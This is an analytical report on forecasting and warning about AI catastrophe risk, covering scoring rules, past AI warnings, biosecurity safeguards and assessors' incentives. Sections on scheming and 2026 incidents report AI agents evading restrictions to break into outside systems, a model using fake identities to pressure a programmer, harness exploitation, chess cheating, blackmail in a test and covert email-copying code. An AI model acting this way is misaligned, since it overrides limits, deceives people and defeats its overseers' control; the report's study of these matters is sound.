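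Sunstein is writing about regulation, which often costs much more than a warning. A government can pay for better monitoring when a catastrophe is too unlikely to justify a ban, just as a town can prepare its buses before it evacuates.

An assessor may not need an exact probability. Sunstein describes cases where experts know only that the chance of catastrophe lies within a range, such as 1% to 5%. If the threshold for a warning is 1 in 1,000, every probability in that range justifies one. If the range runs from one in a billion to 5%, it falls on both sides of the threshold, and the assessor can only report that the formula does not determine whether to warn.

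### Scoring forecasts of rare disasters

Anyone can score an assessor who publishes probabilities. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an assessor believes the probability is b but reports r, the expected score is

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r²,

which is lowest when r equals b. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can expect to do best by reporting what they believe. An assessor who believes that a harm has a 5% chance expects a score of 0.0475 for saying so, 0.05 for saying 0% and 0.25 for saying 50%. Both silence and exaggeration therefore make the expected score worse.

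An honest assessor may need many forecasts to show a better score than a dishonest one. Suppose one assessor correctly gives each of a series of unrelated hazards a 5% chance, and another always says 0%. After one hazard, there is only a 5% chance that the honest assessor has the better score. After 100 hazards, the chance is still only 88%. For hazards such as pandemics, no one can wait for that many cases before deciding which assessor to believe. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said a harm had no chance of happening, but only after the harm has happened.

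Scoring also has to include the occasions when no disaster occurs. Lerch and colleagues, in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), show that a proper rule stops being proper if critics apply it only after extreme events. Suppose five of the 100 hazards occur, and an alarmist has given every one a 90% chance. The alarmist's total score is 77, far worse than the honest assessor's 4.75. But an inquiry that examined only the five disasters would give the alarmist 0.05 and the honest assessor about 4.5. Official inquiries usually follow disasters, so they can easily reward exaggeration.

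*Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers a solution for quantities such as rainfall. The method gives more weight to errors in the part of the range that matters most, but still scores every forecast, including those for ordinary days. This works for weather because forecasters make thousands of forecasts and soon learn the results.

### Why nobody can confirm a forecast of human extinction

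Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen, because otherwise nobody is left to score them. The best score therefore always goes to whoever said 0%. A proper scoring rule stops rewarding forecasters for reporting their true probabilities here too, but the bias is towards reassurance.

An assessor who fails to warn of extinction also faces no later penalty. If an assessor loses 8 units from a false alarm, the private threshold is 8/(8 + 0), or 100%, so an assessor who cared only about reputation would never warn. Assessors would also lose their own lives, but this is a reason to warn only if the warning makes survival more likely. Suppose an assessor values survival at 10,000 units, and one more warning would prevent a real extinction one time in a thousand. An assessor who stays silent when the danger is real then loses an expected 10 units, and the threshold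 falls to 8/(8 + 10), or 44%.

Survivors also cannot use their record of survival to tell which of two estimates of extinction risk was right. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of extinction at 1% a year and another at 0.01%. Anyone alive after 50 years will have seen 50 years without extinction, whichever figure is correct. An observer of many planets could tell the two risks apart, because about 40% of the planets at the higher risk would have lost their inhabitants by then, compared with 0.5% of those at the lower risk. People on a single planet cannot make that comparison, and philosophers disagree about how much people can infer from their own survival.

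Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, suggest also using reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. This works even for questions that nobody will live to check. But it measures agreement, so if skilled forecasters all make the same mistake, someone who predicts that mistake will score well, much as economists protect their reputations by making the same errors as their peers.

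Another approach is to check how well the same people forecast nearer events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists in global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on subjects such as renewable energy and AI benchmarks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

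This result gives no reason to prefer the 1% estimate over the 6% estimate. Even if one group had clearly done better, skill at forecasting renewable energy might not carry over to forecasting extinction. But for a precaution with a threshold of 1 in 1,000, either estimate would justify a warning.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that officials should not use such figures at all. Their critic Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, describes their position in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* as covering forecasts of unique or rare events in any system that is not purely physical. An asteroid strike would be an exception, since astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits. Hickman replies that assigning probabilities to the unique or rare events their position covers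 can still be useful for policy.

One argument for using the figures is that governments cannot avoid estimating the risk, because any decision about whether to spend money on a precaution implies an estimate. Sunstein is unconvinced by this kind of reasoning. He notes that one could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors react to cars and strangers, but that does not mean the dogs know the odds. An implied estimate may be no better than a guess. An assessor who publishes a range and the reasons for it at least lets officials see whether the case for a precaution depends on guesswork.

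## How warnings about AI have fared so far

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but many warnings about AI concern nearer or smaller events. The table sorts six of these warnings by verdict, based on evidence up to November 2026. "Never acted on" describes how people responded to a warning, not whether it was correct, so it can appear alongside any other verdict.

| Date | Warning | Verdict |
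|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | People could use text generators such as GPT-2 to produce fake news, abuse and spam | Refuted for GPT-2, as far as anyone has found; borne out for later systems |
| March 2023 | Nobody can reliably control the most powerful AI systems, so companies should pause their training | Never acted on; the claim about control is partly borne out |
| May 2023 | AI could cause human extinction | Unsettled |
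| September 2024 | An AI system may break into other computers to complete a task | Borne out |
| April 2025 | AI could far surpass people by the end of 2027 | Unsettled, and running late |
| May 2025 | An AI model might help people with little training to make biological weapons | Unsettled |

### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a little-known research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a program trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing as possible misuses. OpenAI released only a much smaller version of the model. It called this decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged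 that other researchers could reproduce the model.

Many researchers accused OpenAI of a media stunt when it withheld the full GPT-2 model, according to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019). Sam Bowman of New York University said the decision would slow research down without making anyone safer in the long term. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and the chip maker Nvidia, said, "We're still very far away from the risks." *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reports that some specialists thought the model was nothing special and should not be in the news. Others defended OpenAI, including Howard, who thought it had done the right thing but explained it badly. Wired's headline described a text generator "too dangerous to make public", which was more than OpenAI had claimed.

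OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019. By then, researchers working with OpenAI had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The delay probably doesn't explain this, because two computer science graduates had published OpenGPT-2, a copy of the full model, in August, and anyone could have misused that. The lack of observed misuse is therefore good evidence that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous.

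The general warning about the technology held up better, much as NASA's broader warning about Arctic ozone held up better than its forecast for 1992. Jack Clark, who helped write the 2019 announcement and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 375* (2024) that every misuse the announcement listed did happen, but mostly with far better systems, much later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. He thinks the most disruptive use so far, which was not on the list, has been generating low-grade text to make money. OpenAI had imagined misuse by skilled, well-funded malicious users, but misuse grew mainly once simple products let anyone use the technology.

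Clark also suspects that withholding the model encouraged rivals to copy it. The cost of training GPT-2 fell quickly in any case, from about $50,000 in 2019 to $250 in 2024 by his estimate. The programmer Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the 2024 figure at about $20. After misjudging the timing, Clark became wary of licences and other strict rules that rest on a confident forecast, though he still wanted governments to monitor what AI systems can do.

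### The two public statements of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no major laboratory paused its training.

The letter contained few predictions. Some of its best-known lines were questions, such as whether people should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", and a question can't be right or wrong. The signatories also gave no date for any disaster, so the absence of one by late 2026 does not prove them wrong.

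The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" made two claims that can be checked. The first was that AI systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks, which later progress has confirmed. The second was that nobody, including the developers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the most powerful systems. In 2026 several companies' systems broke into computers they had no permission to enter, which supports the claim about control for at least some systems under some conditions.

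Within days, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who distrust numerical estimates of extinction risk, called the letter misleading. They argued that easily produced text would not help propagandists much, because the hard part is getting people to read it. Clark's remark in 2024 that the internet "still has integrity" fits this view. They were more worried that people would rely on inaccurate tools, and that hackers would take over AI assistants with access to personal data. Their objection was partly about which risks to warn about.

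On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The statement includes no probability or date, so humanity's continued survival cannot refute it. Arguing that extinction is unlikely would not refute it either, because even a 1% risk would justify the priority. People can check the supporting argument, for example by testing whether AI systems are getting better at dangerous tasks and whether they stay within the limits their developers set.

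### AI 2027 and other dated forecasts

*AI 2027* is much easier to check because it gives dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025. It describes how AI companies might automate their own research during 2027 and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every intellectual task, by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, the AI kills almost everyone.

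In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. According to its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
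| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The forecasters were grading their own work, but they chose the less flattering average. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Taking the predictions one by one gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters also disclosed an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. The length of programming task that AI can handle had grown at 66% of the pace on the faulty graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind it. In February 2026 OpenAI reported faulty tests in at least 59% of the 138 often-failed problems it had audited in the programming benchmark, so part of the shortfall on that benchmark may not be real.

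The grades for predictions without numbers are more generous. In the scenario, AI could give terrorists substantial help in designing biological weapons. The authors marked this as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their danger ratings for biology. But the companies did so as a precaution, so the ratings are weak evidence of the danger. Mazur made a similar mistake when he counted a warning about x-rays as true because regulators had acted on it.

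The authors calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the rapid advance they had set in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If superintelligence has not arrived by January 2028, critics can fairly say the scenario had the wrong date, but a two-year delay would make little difference to anyone deciding whether to prepare.

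Forecasting AI even a year ahead is hard. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. These forecasts mostly concern business, research and politics, so they are only a rough guide to how often warnings of danger fail.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Expert panels have often underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI specialist expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

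The institute found a similar error in biology. In a survey it published in 2025, the median expert thought AI would not match a team of leading virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. Testing showed that an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025.

Forecasters can also overestimate one measure of AI progress while underestimating another. Epoch AI, a research group, helped to analyse a survey in which people forecast AI progress during 2025. According to AI Futures Project, respondents expected the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%, and they expected the leading AI companies to earn about half of what those companies actually earned.

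An assessor who relied on the institute's panels would have warned of some dangerous abilities years too late. But a high score on a written test may not lead to harm, and researchers have examined this most carefully in biology.

### The biological safeguards of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used before. It added classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block detailed help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and made the model harder to steal. The company said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these measures, though it had not established that it was. In one of its tests, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. In July OpenAI took similar precautions for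 ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

Making a weapon takes laboratory work as well as a written plan. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested what novices could do in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to use only the internet. The rest could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers.

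Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the group that had it, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of that group also got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

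### Why the trial does not make the safeguards a false alarm

The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary novices into competent virologists, but it is much weaker evidence against the companies' claim that they could not rule out a serious danger.

So few participants finished the core tasks that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, it would have needed roughly 250 people in each group. Treating the result as proof of safety would be the mistake that Grandjean criticizes in studies of chemicals.

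The trial also measured how AI affects a typical novice, but the danger may come from unusual people. A determined attacker might know more biology, get better answers out of the models and keep trying for years. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. But an attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do, and the researchers simplified some of the tasks.

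Newer models may give more help. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a safety report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its assessment concerns skilled groups, which the trial did not study.

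The absence of an attack so far is not much evidence against the warnings either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a man-made epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. Even at the higher figure, a year without such an epidemic is 98.5% likely.

The safeguards could be worth having at a much lower risk than that. Suppose they cost society $100 million a year and would prevent an epidemic that costs $100 billion. They would then break even if AI added about 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of such an epidemic, and the experts' estimates imply that it adds 1.2. The experts may have overestimated this. Experts and superforecasters who predicted the trial's results expected AI to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, but the trial found no such increase. If the experts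 overestimated the added risk tenfold, it would be 0.12 percentage points, and the safeguards would barely be justified. They would not be justified if attackers could easily switch to an equally capable model without safeguards, because they would then prevent very little.

### Claims that AI systems scheme

Some researchers warn that AI systems already scheme, meaning they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers do not want. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that the evidence was too weak to support strong claims either way. They worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose job is to look for such dangers, so they had no obvious motive to play them down.

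"Lessons from a Chimp: AI 'Scheming' and the Quest for Ape Language" compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The trainers were fond of their animals and noted down the most impressive signs. Enthusiasm faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded everything his chimpanzee Nim signed and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim.

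Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in work on AI. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 hired an online worker to solve a puzzle that keeps out bots, and claimed to be blind. Those who tell it often leave out that a researcher had suggested the website and operated it on the model's behalf. In a study of cheating at chess, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, but these may just have been bad moves. The critics accept that one model, o3, did cheat, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. In another study, a model blackmailed a fictional employee in a scenario written to rule out other ways for the model to reach its goal.

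They also propose a useful control for tests in which a model is told both to finish a task and to shut itself down, and sometimes does not shut down. Researchers could give the same model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it is just as inconsistent about desserts, its failure to shut down is no sign of a drive to survive.

Summerfield and colleagues wanted better experiments because they took the danger of scheming seriously. They did not conclude that scheming was impossible or even unlikely in future.

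### The agents that reached outside systems in 2026

Stronger evidence came the following year from real computer systems. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that the agents were taking a test of hacking skills and got around the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them. Google, Meta and Anthropic also admitted that their models had entered real systems without permission, but traced this to test environments wrongly left connected to the internet.

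Part of the critique does not apply to these incidents, because nobody wrote a story to tempt the agents into attacking a real company. But scheming also requires a misaligned goal, and these agents broke rules in pursuit of a goal that people had given them. OpenAI described the break-in as a by-product of trying to pass the test.

A case that Anthropic disclosed on 23 October comes closer to scheming. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious software. The model was hard to steer away from the attack even after Anthropic told it that real people were involved. It was taking a test for the UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues had written their critique. The deception was real, although the test had again supplied the goal.

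People had predicted this kind of behaviour in general terms for years. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources, because resources help with most goals. In 2016 Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, and five co-authors described how a system might find an unintended way to score well on its task. None of these researchers said when this would happen or what it would look like.

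OpenAI itself reported a closer precedent in September 2024. Its model o1 was attempting a hacking exercise when the target computer failed to start. The model found a badly secured program that controlled the test machines, used it to start a new copy of the target, and read the answer. OpenAI called this benign but noted elements of power-seeking. The report came 22 months before the attack on Hugging Face, though OpenAI did not predict that hundreds of agents would cooperate against another company.

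*AI 2027* described a scenario in which an AI in early 2027 could hack into other computers, install copies of itself there and avoid detection, but it left open whether the AI would try. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so earlier than the scenario's date, but they were trying to pass a test rather than to survive.

The most specific warning signs appeared within OpenAI in the weeks before the attack, and the company has conceded that they could have prompted an earlier response. Nobody outside OpenAI could have seen them, so if anyone missed a warning in this case, it was the company.

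Critics of the industry blame many of the incidents on poor security. This fits the argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that companies can control AI largely with familiar methods, such as monitoring programs and limiting their access. Disconnecting the test environments would have prevented the incidents at Google, Meta and Anthropic, but it is a less complete answer for OpenAI, whose agents got around existing restrictions.

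Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2023 letter, called the events a "significant loss of control". Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* pairs his remark with a definition from the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, under which people lose control when they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI stopped its agents, but only after the break-in, so whether the case qualifies depends on how strictly one reads "reliably".

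The newspaper also reports OpenAI's disclosure on 18 November that one of its agents had written programs that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the cause was safety training meant to help its models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

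## What assessors of AI catastrophe risk by warning and by staying silent

OpenAI had signs of trouble before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but nobody outside the company could see them. Outside assessors depend on published research and whatever access developers grant. METR, for example, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, usually works with the developer's cooperation.

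The table shows who would probably notice each assessor's errors. These are inferences from who holds the evidence and who is accountable to whom, because no AI catastrophe has yet tested them.

| Assessor | Who would notice a false alarm | Who would notice a missed warning | Who would probably take the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of the International AI Safety Report | Critics in industry and government, within months | Journalists rereading the report after a disaster | The chair |
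| UN scientific panel | Member states, by the next report | Member states, after a disaster | The co-chairs, or none of the 40 members |
| Government institutes | The developer, within days | Legislators holding an inquiry | The institute and its minister |
| Independent evaluators such as METR | The developer and other researchers, within weeks | Anyone who can quote a reassuring test result | The developer, then the evaluator |
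| Developers' safety staff | Managers, as soon as a launch slips | Investigators who can read internal messages | The company |
| Individual researchers | Everyone, if the forecast had a date | Almost nobody | Nobody in particular |

A researcher who stays silent risks almost nothing from a missed warning, while institutes and evaluators risk the most because they examine particular models and often publish results with a date on them.

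### Four futures for 2030

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

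Both are mistakes by officials. The report recommends no policies, so critics can fault only its description of the evidence. A disclaimer says that Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report, but that the report does not necessarily represent his views or those of any other contributor. Critics could therefore blame him for a mistake, but they could not show that he had believed it.

The four scenarios used for progress up to 2030 come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

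| Scenario | What AI could do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help |
| Progress slows | Work as a useful assistant that can use a computer but struggles to learn new skills |
| Progress continues | Complete many professional tasks that take people a month, with people setting the direction |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at intellectual work |

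Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible, give no probabilities for them, and see little agreement among experts about which is most likely. One of the four will probably look about right in 2030 whatever happens, so the range can hardly prove to be a false alarm or a missed warning.

The wide range protects the authors, but they may still have chosen it honestly. Sayash Kapoor helped write the report, and its advisers included Arvind Narayanan and Stuart Russell, who is far more worried than Kapoor or Narayanan about losing control of AI. A team like this would struggle to agree on a narrow forecast. The authors also publish numbers when they have them. In one pilot study, AI forecasting specialists gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years, while superforecasters gave 8%.

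One way to find out is to ask each author privately how likely each scenario is. If most gave all four a serious chance, the range reflects uncertainty. If half were confident of a slowdown and half of an acceleration, it reflects disagreement. If most expected rapid progress but published the full range to avoid looking alarmist, it reflects self-protection. Drafts would also show whether reviewers removed alarming claims more often than reassuring ones. The IPCC publishes its drafts and reviewers' comments, and Bengio's team could do the same.

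A track record would be another test, if the authors attached probabilities to their ranges. A range with an 80% probability should contain the outcome about four times in five. The chance that 20 unrelated ranges would all do so is about 1%, so if that happened, the authors would have been either lucky or too cautious.

The "progress stalls" scenario, in which the rapid gains stop after 2025, has already become less likely. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, about as fast as before. Progress could still stop before 2030, but that scenario would now get less weight in a range meant to be informative.

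A careless figure may harm assessors more than a wide range would, as the glacier date harmed the IPCC. According to the key points of the chapter on future capabilities, the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. The main text gives about 3,000-fold if the current trend continues. Fivefold annual growth comes to 125-fold in three years and about 3,000-fold in five, so the two figures probably count from different years. A hostile reader could still present them as a contradiction.

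### How the UN panel reaches agreement

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in 2025. The panel has 40 members from 37 countries and is co-chaired by Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Its first report, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), came out on 1 July. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. It warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gave no probability.

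The panel also describes an evidence dilemma, but its summary mentions only that policymakers may be too late to act by the time they have the evidence they need. Bengio and colleagues had also named the danger of acting too early.

According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa said the panel had been deliberately cautious and included only findings with broad scientific support. In a United Nations transcript of the launch, she calls the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and explains that 40 scientists who have to agree "don't drift toward the most alarming claim". Brysse and colleagues had to infer a similar tendency in climate assessments from interviews and failed projections, while Ressa openly described it as the panel's method.

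Suppose the 40 members privately put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 40%. The strongest warning they would all accept is that the risk is at least 1%, although their average estimate is about 20%. If only 36 members had to agree, they could say at least 5%. Requiring unanimity also weakens reassurance, since the strongest reassurance all 40 would accept is that the risk is at most 40%. A consensus rule therefore makes a danger look smaller mainly when a panel publishes the minimum without the maximum, or when readers mistake the minimum for a best estimate. The UN panel's rule is looser than unanimity, because no member has to endorse every point.

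News outlets ran Reuters' coverage of the report under very different headlines, including Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* and The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments not to wait. At the launch, an Al Jazeera correspondent asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to check new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence, though Ressa admitted that this might sound like "a cop-out".

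In September the panel faced the opposite problem. *Facts Over Fear* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in the Deccan Chronicle, covered the panel's warning against "apocalyptic" rhetoric. It also mentioned an engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July and thought it might already be too late to prevent AI from wiping out humanity. Panel members may have sincerely thought such claims went beyond the evidence. They also had a reputation to protect, and newspapers could easily have confused their July warning with much stronger ones.

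### Testers inside and outside the companies

The UN panel calls independent assessment institutions "embryonic" and finds that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, can test some models before release because the developers let them. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason to avoid alarming claims it cannot prove, since the developer could offer less access next time.

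An institute can reduce this risk by reporting what a model did rather than predicting what it will do. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, the British institute reported on tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its hacking safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task. Critics can dispute how realistic the simulation was, but the result does not become a false alarm just because no real attack follows. Such a result could still come too late to be useful. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra more than three weeks before the report.

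METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although some have given it free access and computing credits. In August 2025 it concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, copying itself beyond human control or sabotaging its developers. If GPT-5 had done one of these things, critics could have quoted this conclusion against METR, much as prosecutors in L'Aquila used De Bernardinis's television interview. METR reduces this danger by publishing the limits of its methods. In 2026 it warned that its measurements of how long a task AI can complete are unreliable above 16 hours.

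AI developers' safety staff have the best information about the risks and can lose the most by warning others. Until May 2024, OpenAI could cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, refused and expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the rule after press reports, and he kept his shares. A California law, SB 53, now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

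The law cannot remove the ordinary consequences of a false alarm inside a company. If an employee delays a launch over a danger that turns out to be imaginary, managers and colleagues will know who caused the delay, but if the employee says nothing and the model does harm, the public will probably blame the company.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Someone who wants to restrict a product usually has to show that it is dangerous. But developers adopted biological safeguards in 2025 because their tests, in Bengio and colleagues' words, "could not rule out the possibility" of danger. Adelman recommends the same reversal of the burden of proof for environmental standards.

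Proving safety takes far more evidence than failing to find danger. To be 95% confident that fewer than one novice in 100 could complete a dangerous task with a model's help, a developer would have to watch about 300 novices try and all fail. To be as confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000. Few companies would run such a trial for each new model, so the most careful ones often won't be able to rule out a danger even when it is small.

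The phrase also protects whoever uses it. It describes the limits of the tests, so it stays true if no attack ever happens, and if one does, the company can say it gave a warning. But the phrase is equally true whether the danger is 0.01% or 40%. If developers use it for every new model, officials may stop paying attention, which would be a cry-wolf effect even though there were no false alarms.

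How much a developer is willing to lose is better evidence of how seriously it takes a danger. Suppose a company could fix a problem by delaying release for a month, at a cost of $300 million. A harmful release would cost the public $100 billion, of which the company would pay $5 billion. By the threshold formula, delay is worthwhile for the public if the chance of harm is above 0.3%, but for the company only if it is above about 6%. At 2%, the company would save money on average by releasing the model, and the public could not tell from the words "cannot rule out" that it should object.

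The safeguards of 2025 let companies keep selling their models. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 disrupted its business more. Reuters reported that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking, the highest in its safety policy. It stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it decided that the model had reached that level, but two days later it began releasing it with limits on what most customers could do.

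At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed to stay reliably within the limits of its task in internal tests. The decision also followed a summer of damaging incidents. These few decisions suggest that saying a danger "cannot be ruled out" is enough to prompt precautions that require little sacrifice, but that larger sacrifices require evidence of danger.

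Anthropic moved in the other direction in February 2026. According to Semafor, it dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic could reasonably argue that if a rival would soon release something equally dangerous, a delay might prevent only a tenth of the harm, which would raise the public's threshold in the example from 0.3% to about 3%. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and it always favours the decision that makes more money. In August, Anthropic nevertheless paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models broke into outside systems.

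### Attention, money and the charge of advertising

Warnings can also bring rewards. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why his warning had attracted so much attention when so many similar ones had not. Most people who raise the alarm are therefore unlikely to become famous. Coxon's warning also seems to have cost him money, since NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested.

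Funding is a steadier incentive. Much of the money for research on catastrophic AI risk comes from donors who already think the danger is serious, so a researcher who concluded otherwise might find it harder to get the next grant. Researchers at AI companies have the opposite problem, because a warning could delay products their employers need to ship.

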